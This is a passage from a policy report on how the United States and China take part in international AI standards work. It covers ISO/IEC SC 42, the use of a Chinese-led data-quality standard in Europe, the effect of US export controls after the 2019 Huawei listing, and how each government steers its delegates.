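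Most of the domestic additions are in the list of risks. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) names both algorithmic discrimination and "ideological erosion" as ethical risks. SESEC also lists "information cocoons", the narrowing of what people see when software keeps showing them more of the same. Companies in Europe or America would recognise algorithmic discrimination and information cocoons as risks, but few would have a procedure for ideological erosion.

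CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry. SESEC expects the standard, though voluntary, to become a condition for market access in practice, because other voluntary Chinese standards have done so. It advises European suppliers to prepare for requests from state-affiliated and large private customers. American suppliers would presumably get the same requests.

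Some of the committee's work has no obvious international precedent. In April 2026 it reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing, including methods for training one model on accelerators from different manufacturers. Such methods are especially useful in a country that cannot freely buy the best American chips. One draft, on a common programming model for different chips, drew overwhelmingly negative comments because many manufacturers could not meet its requirements.

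### A Chinese-led standard in Europe

ISO/IEC 5259-4 is the Chinese-led standard with the best evidence of use abroad. SC 42 published it in July 2024 as part of a series on data quality for machine learning. It describes how an organisation should plan its data needs, collect and label data, check and improve its quality, remove personal details where necessary, and dispose of data it no longer needs. A company training a system to read road signs could use it to organise the people who label the photographs. The standard does not prescribe particular platforms or tools.

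China led the project, but SC 42's working group on data was responsible for it, according to the German catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The group's convenor, David Boyd, is American. As with the knowledge engineering standard, people from both countries had to keep the project moving.

Chinese officials presented the result as a success in November 2026. Fu's *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026) reported that Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, told a press conference on 24 November that EU institutions had adopted the standard as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. Two days later, Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) carried a similar statement from China's National Data Administration, which put the number of European countries using it as a reference at more than 30. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026) repeated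 Fan's account in an article about whether Chinese-led AI standards are used abroad.

CEN, one of Europe's regional standards bodies, approved the ISO/IEC text without modification on 18 May 2025, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). National standards bodies in 34 countries then had until November 2025 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. These national bodies are not EU institutions, and some are from countries outside the EU, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye.

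The claim about compliance is weaker. A European standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act only after the European Commission cites it for that purpose. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. Estonia also adopted the first three parts of the series on the same date, so Europe seems to have adopted a set of useful documents without singling out the Chinese-led one. European experts have been drafting a separate standard on datasets to support the Act. "Technical reference" may mean only that a company could show an assessor that it follows ISO/IEC 5259-4, and that the assessor might find this helpful.

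Chinese officials are also trying to get China's national standards used abroad without going through ISO. People's Daily Overseas Edition reports on a programme to translate 78 of them into 12 languages, after a first batch of 15 that included versions in Khmer and Lao.

### How much agreement a common text shows

Faveri and colleagues use the term "regulatory interoperability" for intentional overlap between countries' rules, such as when several countries build the same standard into their regulations. The United States and China have little of this in AI. Their clearest common ground is the duties in ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a certified company in either country to assess risks, keep records and audit itself. This overlap is modest but practical, because two certified companies doing business could each ask the other for a known document and expect to find the same headings in it.

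The two countries agree on the duty to assess risk but not on which risks matter. The risks China has added include ideological erosion. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its own framework. Both governments were adjusting the list of harms to suit their politics, and neither needed to reopen the ISO text because it leaves the list open. This openness helped the committee reach consensus, but it also means the consensus tells us less about how much the two countries agree.

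Companies that meet a voluntary standard must still comply with Chinese regulation when they operate in China. Providers of public generative AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, even if they hold an ISO certificate. Providers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, institutions also review the ethics of their own AI work, outside experts examine high-risk cases, and the results are closely linked to the regulator's security assessments.

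These security assessments have numerical pass marks, unlike ISO/IEC 42001. Under requirements that TC260 issued in 2024, at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those on a list of harmless questions. American developers measure refusals in much the same way. But the forbidden content includes violations of "core socialist values", so the Chinese assessment could accept an answer that an American tester would mark as a failure.

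The United States keeps its most sensitive testing in national and allied channels. In November 2024 it launched a network of government AI safety institutes whose work includes testing advanced models. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists nine other initial members, not including China. The same month, NIST announced a task force of American agencies to test models for risks in areas such as biological, chemical and nuclear security. ANSI, which reported both developments, also runs the secretariat of SC 42, the committee in which Chinese experts help write the general testing standards.

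## How US export controls decide who may take part

US export controls restrict what Americans may tell some Chinese engineers, but they don't bar Chinese engineers from international standards committees. They can still have nearly the same effect as a ban if American companies decide that attending is too risky. The main test came in May 2019, when the Commerce Department restricted dealings with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The IEEE kept its standards meetings open to Huawei's staff, although for eleven days it barred them from reviewing unpublished papers. American companies' legal doubts lasted much longer, and Commerce issued three rules between 2020 and 2024 to resolve them.

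### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to technology as well as goods and software. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the process settings for making a chip. An engineer can export it by sending an email or answering a question. Even within the United States, the regulations generally treat giving controlled technology to a visiting foreign engineer as an export to that engineer's country.

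US export controls normally matter little for standards work, because most low-level technology is not on the Commerce Control List. Americans can usually share such technology, known as EAR99, with Chinese companies without a licence. The Entity List removes that freedom for the foreign parties it names, which the US government reasonably believes are acting, or might act, against its national security or foreign policy interests. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury add a party by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019). One department can therefore keep a company on the list when the others want to remove it.

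The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which gives the rules as of August 2026, places published information outside the regulations, whoever receives it. Requiring a licence to share such information with Huawei would achieve little, because the company could already read it. The exemption also covers information released at a meeting "generally accessible to the interested public", and papers submitted to the organisers of such a meeting. Engineers can therefore discuss an unpublished draft if the meeting is open.

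In 2019 the IEEE told its members that organisers of an "open" meeting could charge only fees reasonably related to its cost, had to intend that all interested and technically qualified people could attend, and had to let attendees take notes. Closed meetings were riskier because an American who shared information there was giving it to a few selected people, possibly including Huawei staff, and could not claim to be making it public.

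In 2019, an American in SC 42 would probably have had a weaker claim to this exemption than one in an IEEE working group. National bodies choose SC 42's experts and its meetings are closed to the press, so the meetings are harder to describe as open, even though ISO and IEC sell the finished standards to anyone.

### The Huawei listing and the IEEE

The listing took effect on 16 May 2019 and covered Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a US indictment of Huawei on 13 counts, including violations of US sanctions on Iran. It does not mention Huawei's work on standards. From that day, anyone sending Huawei an item subject to the export regulations needed a licence, and Commerce's policy was to refuse licences by default.

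The IEEE is a New York corporation, so it must obey US law wherever its members meet. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, acted first. Its *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual*, issued on 19 May, relied on the exemption for open meetings. Listed companies and their staff could attend public standards sessions, propose and present technology, and vote. Other participants could discuss and vote on those proposals. The statement did not cover private conversations, about which participants were to consult their own lawyers. It also barred Huawei staff from technical discussions in closed leadership meetings.

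The next day, Commerce issued a 90-day licence. Among other things, it let Americans work with Huawei as necessary to develop standards for 5G mobile networks in recognised international bodies such as the IEEE, ISO and the ITU. It did not cover AI standards, so Americans working on those still had to rely on the general exemptions.

On 22 May the IEEE issued a second statement, for activities other than standards. Huawei staff could remain members, attend open conferences and submit papers. But they could not see other people's submissions until the IEEE had accepted them for publication, so they could not do ordinary peer review. On 24 May the IEEE added that a Huawei employee could stay on as editor-in-chief of a journal but should let someone else accept technical submissions. The IEEE Standards Association reissued its own statement on 23 May, keeping the same rights to attend, propose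 and vote.

| Activity | Open to Huawei staff, 22–24 May? | Open to Huawei staff, 2 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Open standards meetings, including votes | Yes | Yes |
| Submitting papers and attending open conferences | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewing papers before acceptance | No | Yes |
| Editing a journal | Yes, but not handling papers before acceptance | Yes |
| Closed technical discussions | No | No |
| Ordering an IEEE mug from the United States | No | Yes, to a home address |

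The limits on reviewers and editors became widely known on 29 May and caused an uproar in China. The China Computer Federation, the country's leading association of computer scientists, cut ties with an IEEE division (Tang, 2019, *IEEE Reverses Restrictions on Huawei Peer Review Participation*). On 31 May China's commerce ministry announced a plan for an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies and individuals it judged to be harming Chinese companies. Many observers saw the plan as retaliation for the Huawei listing itself, of which the IEEE dispute was only a minor consequence.

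Ten Chinese scientific associations then published an open letter accusing the IEEE of politicizing academic exchange. The signatories included the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, according to Lin's *IEEE reverses ban on Huawei after backlash from Chinese scientists*. Hours later, on the evening of 2 June in the United States, the IEEE let Huawei staff review and edit papers again. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reported that the US government had told the IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publication activities.

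The regulations had not changed in those eleven days. The IEEE had first treated a manuscript under review as unpublished technology, but its revised answers to members' questions (IEEE, 2019) treated reviewing as part of publication, and so as exempt. The IEEE described its original decision as an attempt to protect volunteers and members from legal risk. The ten associations' letter probably came too late to prompt the government's advice, though the protests of the previous few days may have made the IEEE more eager to get it. IEEE (2019) also distinguished listed companies from their employees, so an employee could now order the mug.

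Confusion about standards meetings continued after the reversal. On 4 June, nearly three weeks after Huawei was listed, Benjamin Rolfe, who chaired a task group in the IEEE committee responsible for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, asked whether his group could still have technical discussions with Huawei employees. The Standards Association's statement barred listed parties from "meetings or communications that involve technical discussions", and technical discussion is the main purpose of a standards meeting. That sentence was in a paragraph about leadership meetings, but Rolfe (2019), in *Clarification of what "technical discussion" are covered by the IEEE-SA statement*, said the text did not make clear that the restriction applied only to those meetings. An IEEE official replied the same day that it applied only to closed sessions.

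The Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association, which sets formats for memory cards, restricted Huawei's participation in May 2019 and restored it within days. In November 2019, the RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open standard for processor design, announced that it would move its legal base from the United States to Switzerland to reassure members worried about American trade restrictions. An organisation that moves abroad is less exposed to US law, but its American members must still comply with that law.

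### Why American companies held back

The IEEE could keep its own meetings open, but it could not tell companies what their engineers could safely discuss outside them. It had warned members that violating export controls could lead to large fines or prison. A company lawyer weighing that risk against the benefit of one meeting had good reason to keep an engineer at home, particularly if the engineer might meet Huawei staff outside the open sessions.

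In explaining its July 2024 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wrote that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed parties were taking part. Some standards bodies had also come to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. A control meant to restrict Huawei had therefore also restricted American engineers, while engineers from many other countries could often keep talking to Huawei.

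Nine relevant public comments on the 2022 version of the rule describe the problem from inside organisations. One participant expected its legal department to forbid it from attending any meeting where a listed party might be present. Others described having to check membership lists repeatedly because Commerce could list another company at any time. One organisation said the limits on sharing information deprived it of potentially urgent warnings about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. This matters for AI safety because SC 42's project on incident reporting would depend on much the same kind of exchange.

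The commenters wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to stress the harm, and Commerce gave no count of missed meetings or withdrawn proposals. Still, Commerce was admitting that its own controls had backfired, which makes the general claim more believable. It is less clear whether AI committees were harmed as much as telecommunications committees, because Huawei was especially prominent in telecommunications.

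In October 2019 the Commerce Department also added SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, three of China's best-known AI developers at the time, to its Entity List. Americans who had just learned the rules for meeting with Huawei now had to ask whether the same rules applied to these companies.

### How Commerce changed the rules

Commerce extended the temporary licence several times, until August 2020. Before it ran out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) issued a rule letting Americans release certain technology to Huawei without a licence to develop or revise a standard in a standards organisation. Unlike the temporary licence, the rule was not confined to 5G. Commerce said American participation in standards would influence the future of technologies including AI and autonomous vehicles, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Clears Way for US Companies to More Fully Engage*.

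The 2020 rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so it did not help someone meeting with SenseTime. It also relied on formal definitions of "standard" and "standards organization", and companies were unsure which activities met them. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, the underlying worry was whether a technical conversation about unpublished material could break the law because of who else was present.

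The September 2022 rule dropped those two definitions and covered the "standards-related activity" itself. It applied to all parties on the Entity List under the main listing provision, and it added some encryption technology. But it did not apply to the more than 400 parties that Commerce had listed under other provisions since June 2020. It also covered only voluntary standards. Five commenters objected to this condition because engineers writing a voluntary standard cannot know whether a government will later make it mandatory.

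In July 2024 Commerce took a simpler approach and placed qualifying standards work outside the regulations, as it had long done with published information.

| Measure | Who could receive the technology | What Americans could share | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 temporary licence | Huawei and 68 affiliates | Whatever 5G standards work required, within existing controls | Work in a recognised international body |
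| June 2020 rule | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Certain low-level technology and software | Work on a "standard" in a "standards organization" |
| September 2022 rule | Parties on the Entity List under its main provision | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption | Intent to publish a voluntary standard |
| July 2024 rule | Anyone, as far as these regulations are concerned | The same as in 2022 | A published standard, or intent to publish one |

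An American relying on the 2024 rule must meet two tests. First, the technology must be classified as EAR99, be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or be one of the specified kinds of encryption technology. Second, the work must concern a standard that is already public or that the participants intend to publish. There can be a charge for the standard, as long as any interested member of the public can buy it or join the organisation that supplies it. The rule also covers testing and certification after publication, which the earlier wording had left unclear.

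Suppose an American engineer and a Huawei engineer join the same SC 42 call about testing generative AI. If the American proposes a definition of "red teaming", the regulations do not apply, because a definition is not technology as they define it. An unpublished method for scoring a model's answers might be technology, but it would probably be EAR99, and the American could explain it without a licence because SC 42 intends to publish the standard. The American would need a licence, even in a standards meeting, to explain how to design an advanced AI chip that runs the test faster, because Commerce controls that technology for more than anti-terrorism reasons.

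The 2024 rule probably helps SC 42 more than it helps the IEEE. An American in SC 42 no longer has to show that the meeting is open to the public, only that the work is for a public standard. Private conversations should also qualify if their purpose is to develop the standard. This restores some protection for the informal talks in which delegates test a compromise, although a cautious lawyer might still worry that the purpose of such talks would be hard to prove.

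The exemption was still in force in August 2026, but it does not protect anyone from other American laws. If the Treasury imposed its own separate sanctions on a Chinese participant, an American could not rely on Commerce's standards rule to avoid them.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

Commerce has since tried to extend Entity List restrictions to companies that the list does not name. It had already added 46 Huawei affiliates to the original 68, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced, but a company can create subsidiaries faster than officials can list them. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, the restrictions automatically apply to any company that is at least half owned by listed parties. This includes indirect ownership, and the stakes of several listed parties are added together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If one listed company owned 30 per cent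 of an AI laboratory and another owned 20 per cent, the laboratory would be covered.

Commerce suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

If the Affiliates Rule returned, the standards exemption would still apply, because the 2024 rule does not depend on who receives the technology. Engineers could keep discussing a draft with a newly restricted laboratory. The Affiliates Rule would mainly complicate related work that is not meant to lead to a published standard, such as a joint research project or a shared prototype. Americans would have to find out who owned the laboratory before starting that work, and ownership can be hard to trace through several layers of companies.

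Under its 2019 guidance, the IEEE did not restrict the staff of an unlisted subsidiary in projects where individuals vote, even if the parent company was on the list. It did restrict them in projects where companies vote, because the parent could take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote. Under the Affiliates Rule, a subsidiary at least half owned by listed parties would itself face the restrictions, so the IEEE might have to restrict its staff in both kinds of project.

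### China's export controls

China can impose similar restrictions. In April 2025 it put 16 American entities on its export control list and banned exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to them. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension of these measures for two months from 10 November 2026. China's suspension therefore runs out at about the same time as the American one. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents both extensions as a result of a high-level trade call a few days earlier.

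A Chinese proposal of 16 October 2026 could affect AI standards more directly. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not giving foreigners access to them through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

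Such a list should not affect most Chinese contributions to SC 42, because a definition or a clause about record-keeping reveals none of the technology that Beijing is trying to control. But if the final list covered, for example, methods for training one model on different makers' chips, a Chinese engineer might need permission before proposing such a method in detail to an international committee.

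Under the American exemption, an American can share qualifying technology if the participants intend to publish the standard later. The Chinese exemption, as AsiaOne describes it, covers only technology that is already public, but experts often bring unpublished ideas to standards committees. A Chinese company could publish a paper first, though this would give its competitors an early look. Beijing could also write an exemption for standards into the final rules, and it has good reason to, because officials who celebrate Chinese-led standards would not want paperwork to delay new ones.

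### Fragility and resilience

Some parts of the system proved fragile in the Huawei episode, but the IEEE's standards meetings were resilient. The Standards Association had guidance ready three days after the listing, and Huawei kept its right to attend and vote throughout. The press coverage of a "Huawei ban" at the IEEE was about journals, so it is weak evidence that standards meetings break down under political pressure.

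American companies' willingness to take part was more fragile. The ban on reviewers lasted eleven days, but Commerce took more than five years after the listing to write an exemption that covered every recipient. Officials had listed a company for other reasons, and a general rule about technology unintentionally restricted standards work too. A future listing could accidentally do similar damage if it relied on a law that has no exemption for standards.

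Commerce restored access mainly for competitive reasons. It argued that other countries would write the standards if Americans stayed away, and that this would threaten national security. Safety played a smaller part, although Commerce cited the UN civil aviation agency, where American and Russian officials both work on international safety rules. This fits Krasner's account of bargaining better than Mitrany's functionalism, since Washington kept the channel open so that its rivals could not use it alone. The exemption is therefore likely to last as long as American officials think American companies gain from attending. If officials came to believe that China was learning more from the meetings than those companies were, they could narrow the exemption on the same national security grounds. Commerce can change these regulations without advance notice or public comment.

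The law also limits how private this cooperation can be. Advocates like standards bodies because they attract little attention, but the US exemption for standards work depends on publishing the result. Two laboratories could meet in private to write a public test for dangerous capabilities, provided they shared only low-level technology. The exemption would not cover them if they wanted to keep the test secret, whether to prevent developers from training models to pass it or to prevent anyone from using it as a guide to causing harm. They would then need another exemption or permission from both governments.

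## How Washington and Beijing steer standards work

Export controls affect which engineers can talk to each other, but governments also influence what those engineers propose. Beijing does this through national plans, targets and approvals. Washington has much less control, because a private organisation, ANSI, holds the American seat in ISO and companies supply most of the experts. Both governments now treat AI standards as a competition, so the work is not strictly apolitical. This may not make cooperation harder, since a country that wants to lead a standard has to persuade other countries to support it.

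### From national plan to Chinese delegate

Current Chinese policy dates from October 2021, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Standardization Outline. Its key fields included AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, according to Kerry. The Outline promised incentives for taking part in standards work. It also called for China to adopt more international standards and to have more say in writing them, in bodies such as ISO and through groups such as BRICS, a club of large emerging economies.

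The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is in charge of carrying this out and oversees the Standardization Administration of China, which votes in ISO. In March 2024 SAMR and 17 other organisations, including the police ministry and the central bank, issued a two-year plan to implement the Outline, *关于印发《贯彻实施〈国家标准化发展纲要〉行动计划（2024—2025年）》的通知* (2024).

China's main guide for AI standards is a 2024 document from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates its goal as "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry". According to SESEC, the ministry wanted at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. Chinese experts could meet the international target without leading work on any of those standards.

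CESI, the secretariat of China's counterpart to SC 42, assigns people to carry out these plans. The committee had 62 expert members and 602 member companies in July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It recruited 23 new experts for SC 42 in 2024, bringing the Chinese total to 106. One of its working groups planned to submit more proposals, seek leading roles in governance, trustworthiness and data, and turn Chinese standards into international ones.

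CESI also keeps companies and officials informed about each other's work. At a meeting it held in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42. A state research academy reported on the ITU, and Alibaba reported on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols. Officials from three ministries and agencies attended. The companies had their own reasons to attend. According to SESEC, Chinese AI firms struggle to meet foreign standards when they expand abroad.

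A Chinese engineer who wants to take part in international standards work probably needs official approval at several points. The website of SAC/TC265, China's committee for superconductivity standards, offers national forms for approving a new ISO or IEC proposal, applying to join a working group and registering for a meeting. AI experts presumably use the same forms. Officials could stop a proposal before any foreign colleague saw it, although the forms don't show how often they do.

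Some local governments have also paid companies for leading international standards, sometimes as much as a million yuan. The superconductivity committee's website includes a template certificate for work on an international standard, which could help someone claim such a reward. These payments can help a small company afford the travel and staff time, but they also give it a reason to choose an easy subject or split one project into several.

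Chinese officials count the results every year. Li (2026) reported in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* that, across all fields, China made 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, 16 per cent more than in 2024. ISO and IEC published 285 China-led standards that year, nearly a quarter of the 1,183 they have published in total.

China has also made progress on adopting international standards. SAMR puts the adoption rate across all fields at 88.9 per cent (China Daily, *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%*, 2026), above the Outline's target of 85 per cent for 2025. The rate looks much lower in AI. In July 2025 the working group responsible for international AI standards reported that it had adopted two key SC 42 standards, on terminology and management systems. By then SC 42 had published about 40 documents.

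### What "led" means in the 78-standards claim

On 24 November 2026, SAMR announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides these into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular industries. Sun Wei, a deputy department head at SAMR, added that China had nearly 400 experts registered for AI work in ISO and IEC, according to Jiemian News' *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026).

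These numbers can be checked against SC 42's programme. In June 2026 ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 under development, a total of 92. If all 78 belonged to SC 42, China would have led 85 per cent of the committee's work.

Most of the 49 industry standards clearly belong elsewhere. SAMR coordinated work on them by 15 Chinese technical bodies, and Fu gives examples in water management, city services and factory maintenance. One of these, a standard on using AI to run cities, had only just been approved as a project. China also started an ISO committee on logistics and provides its secretariat.

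The 29 foundational standards are harder to classify. In December 2025 SESEC named 11 SC 42 projects that Chinese experts had led or were leading. Six were already published, and a seventh, on training models efficiently, was published by June 2026.

| What is counted | Number | Share of SC 42's programme |
|---|---|---|
| All AI standards in SAMR's claim | 78 | Mostly outside SC 42 |
| Foundational standards in SAMR's claim | 29 | 32 per cent, if all belong to SC 42 |
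| SC 42 projects that SESEC names | 11 | 12 per cent of all 92 documents |
| Those published by June 2026 | 7 | 16 per cent of the 43 published |

Of the seven published documents, only two are full International Standards, one on data quality and one on knowledge engineering. Three are Technical Specifications, including one on how people can keep or regain control of an automated AI system. The other two are Technical Reports, which provide information and set no requirements. One of the four unfinished projects revises an earlier Chinese-led document on measuring how well AI systems classify things, so that subject appears twice in the list of 11.

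That leaves 18 foundational standards to explain. SC 42 may have started some of them in 2026, and others may belong to neighbouring committees. For example, SAMR's subjects include human–computer interaction, and JTC 1 has a separate subcommittee on user interfaces. SESEC's list may also be incomplete. The press reports name only a few of the 78 standards, so outsiders cannot check them one by one.

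An older official list suggests what Chinese agencies mean by "led". *2020年国际标准化组织（ISO）发布的我国牵头制修订的国际标准清单* (2021) lists the ISO standards that China led in 2020 and names a Chinese project leader for each. It includes new standards, Technical Reports and revisions, such as the revision of a screw-thread standard first published in 1977. If SAMR used the same method in 2026, its figure counts projects with a Chinese leader, at any stage and of any type.

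The working group makes the decisions, so leading a project in this sense does not mean controlling the text. It is unclear how many of those groups China leads. SESEC's December report lists Chinese convenors for both the data group and the one on computational approaches, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) and SC 42's 2025 business plan both list David Boyd, an American, as convenor of the data group. Either a new convenor took over late in 2025 or SESEC is mistaken.

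The figure of nearly 400 experts also covers much more than SC 42. Sun gave 155 registrations for SC 42 itself, and an expert who joins two groups may count twice. In July 2025, SC 42 had 106 Chinese experts, at most 13 per cent of its total of more than 800. China's share of the projects is similar, at 12 per cent, so it leads about as many as its number of experts would suggest. China is clearly one of the most active members, but it does not dominate the committee.

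SAMR also described a guide to the risks of generative AI as the first international standards proposal on governing that technology. China is leading the project with experts from several other countries. The guide covers risks such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. It was still a committee draft in June 2026 and will become a Technical Specification if the members approve it.

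China may not adopt this guide even though it is leading the project. At a Chinese committee meeting in December 2025, engineers from Alibaba Cloud who contribute to the international draft proposed a national standard on the same subject. One of them said they would borrow the international framework, but that its technical content was unlikely to suit China without major changes. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first, partly to gain a head start.

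### How the United States forms a position

An American proposal usually starts with a company. INCITS runs the American committee that follows SC 42, and companies, universities and public agencies can join it. The members agree on comments and votes, which ANSI submits to ISO. NIST is one of many members, and its staff sometimes hold international posts. Wo Chang of NIST convened SC 42's data group before Boyd.

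Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, describes the government as a convenor and stakeholder in an industry-led system. Under a 1995 law, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. The government can fund research, send experts and choose which standards to require in its contracts, but it cannot order ANSI to vote against a Chinese draft.

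This system's weakness is that companies take part only when they expect to benefit. Kerry reports that they are reluctant to move scientists and engineers from product development to standards work. He suggests clarifying that standards work qualifies for the research tax credit, even in international bodies outside the United States. CESI can recruit 23 experts in a year because the state wants them in SC 42, but Washington has no comparable way to get a leading AI laboratory to send its safety researchers.

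### American policy since 2023

In May 2023 the Biden administration published a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies. It promised more money for research, more American participation, better training and closer work with partner countries. When Kerry wrote in March 2024, Congress still had not funded a planned grant programme to build up standards work.

The strategy kept the industry-led system but made an exception for security, describing the government as "uniquely suited to lead standards development on topics of national security". Kerry worried that reading this broadly would undermine industry's leading role, and advised the government to stick to specific needs, such as standards for its own defence and computer systems. Even a narrow reading would probably cover a test for whether a model could help build a weapon. The subjects that matter most for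 catastrophic risk are therefore among those where Washington has the strongest claim to lead.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more openly competitive. One of its aims was to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted to use America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). This requires American representatives to attend those bodies, so the recommendation supports taking part in them, though not cooperating with China.

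Much of the standards work in America's AI Action Plan was domestic. NIST was to help develop national standards for AI in fields such as healthcare and energy, and to work with industry so that standards for incident response teams covered AI. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out another 54, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

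According to the Wilson Center, the plan's premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. On this view, standards come mainly from market share, because a country that buys American chips, models and software also gets the technical conventions built into them, whatever SC 42 publishes. The White House has listed standards as part of the AI packages it wants companies to export. In June 2026 it also discussed common standards with partner countries at a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on AI and AI supply chains, where 35 countries signed a joint statement.

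In February 2026, at a summit in India, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would rather work with other countries' local technologies than impose global standards. In the same speech he announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, MeriTalk reports. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as finding and booking a flight. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the initiative, which has three parts:

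- helping industry develop agent standards and the United States lead in international ones;
- supporting open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents communicate;
- funding or conducting research on agents' security and on how to establish their identity.

Kratsios's rejection of global standards is consistent with his promotion of American leadership in international ones if by "global standards" he meant rules that an international authority imposes. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg made a similar distinction at an Atlantic Council event in June 2026. He called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

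Nextgov's headline, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, is broader than Helberg's remarks. He objected to bodies that govern, and a committee writing voluntary standards does not govern anyone. The conversations he described were with allies, so they are poor evidence of interest in working with China. Still, the Chinese-led guide on generative AI also includes deepfakes among its risks, and American experts can comment on that draft without a new agreement between the governments.

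Opposition to international governance could still spread to standards bodies. President Trump has ordered officials to leave several international organisations and cut funding for others. The US government is a member of the ITU and could withdraw, but the president could not end American membership of ISO in the same way because ANSI holds it. The administration could tell NIST staff to stop attending, which would leave more of the work to companies.

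China has started its own work on agents. In June 2026 more than 100 participants reviewed GB/Z 185-2026, a series of guidance documents on how agents from different organisations should work together. Drafts in the series covered how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools, which overlaps with the American initiative. An official from the industry ministry urged participants to align with international standards and also to promote Chinese ones abroad, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*.

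An AI agent acting for a bank in one country may need to prove to an agent in another country whom it works for. If the United States and China first build products around their own methods of proving this, SC 42 could later face two established systems and companies unwilling to give up the one they use, as the CCIR did with colour television. Early work on an international standard could avoid this. Both governments want such a standard, but each wants to lead its development.

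### Europe as a third power

The European Union also steers standards work. Under a 2012 regulation, the European Commission can ask recognised European bodies to write standards that replace conflicting national ones. Only about 20 per cent of European standards come from such requests, and experts still draft them. If the Commission finds the standards inadequate, EU law sometimes lets it issue its own technical rules. The AI Act allows this in limited circumstances, and Kerry argues that the Commission should seldom use the power.

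Europe has influence in ISO and IEC beyond its votes. Kerry reports that representatives of EU countries hold most of the secretariat posts in the two organisations. Since 2022, SC 42 has had a group that looks for projects it could develop jointly with Europe's own AI committee, under a cooperation agreement between ISO and its European counterpart. ISO also lists the European Commission among SC 42's liaison organisations. Success in SC 42 can therefore lead to a European standard, which gives both the United States and China a reason to write texts that Europeans will accept.

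### Whether competition damages cooperation

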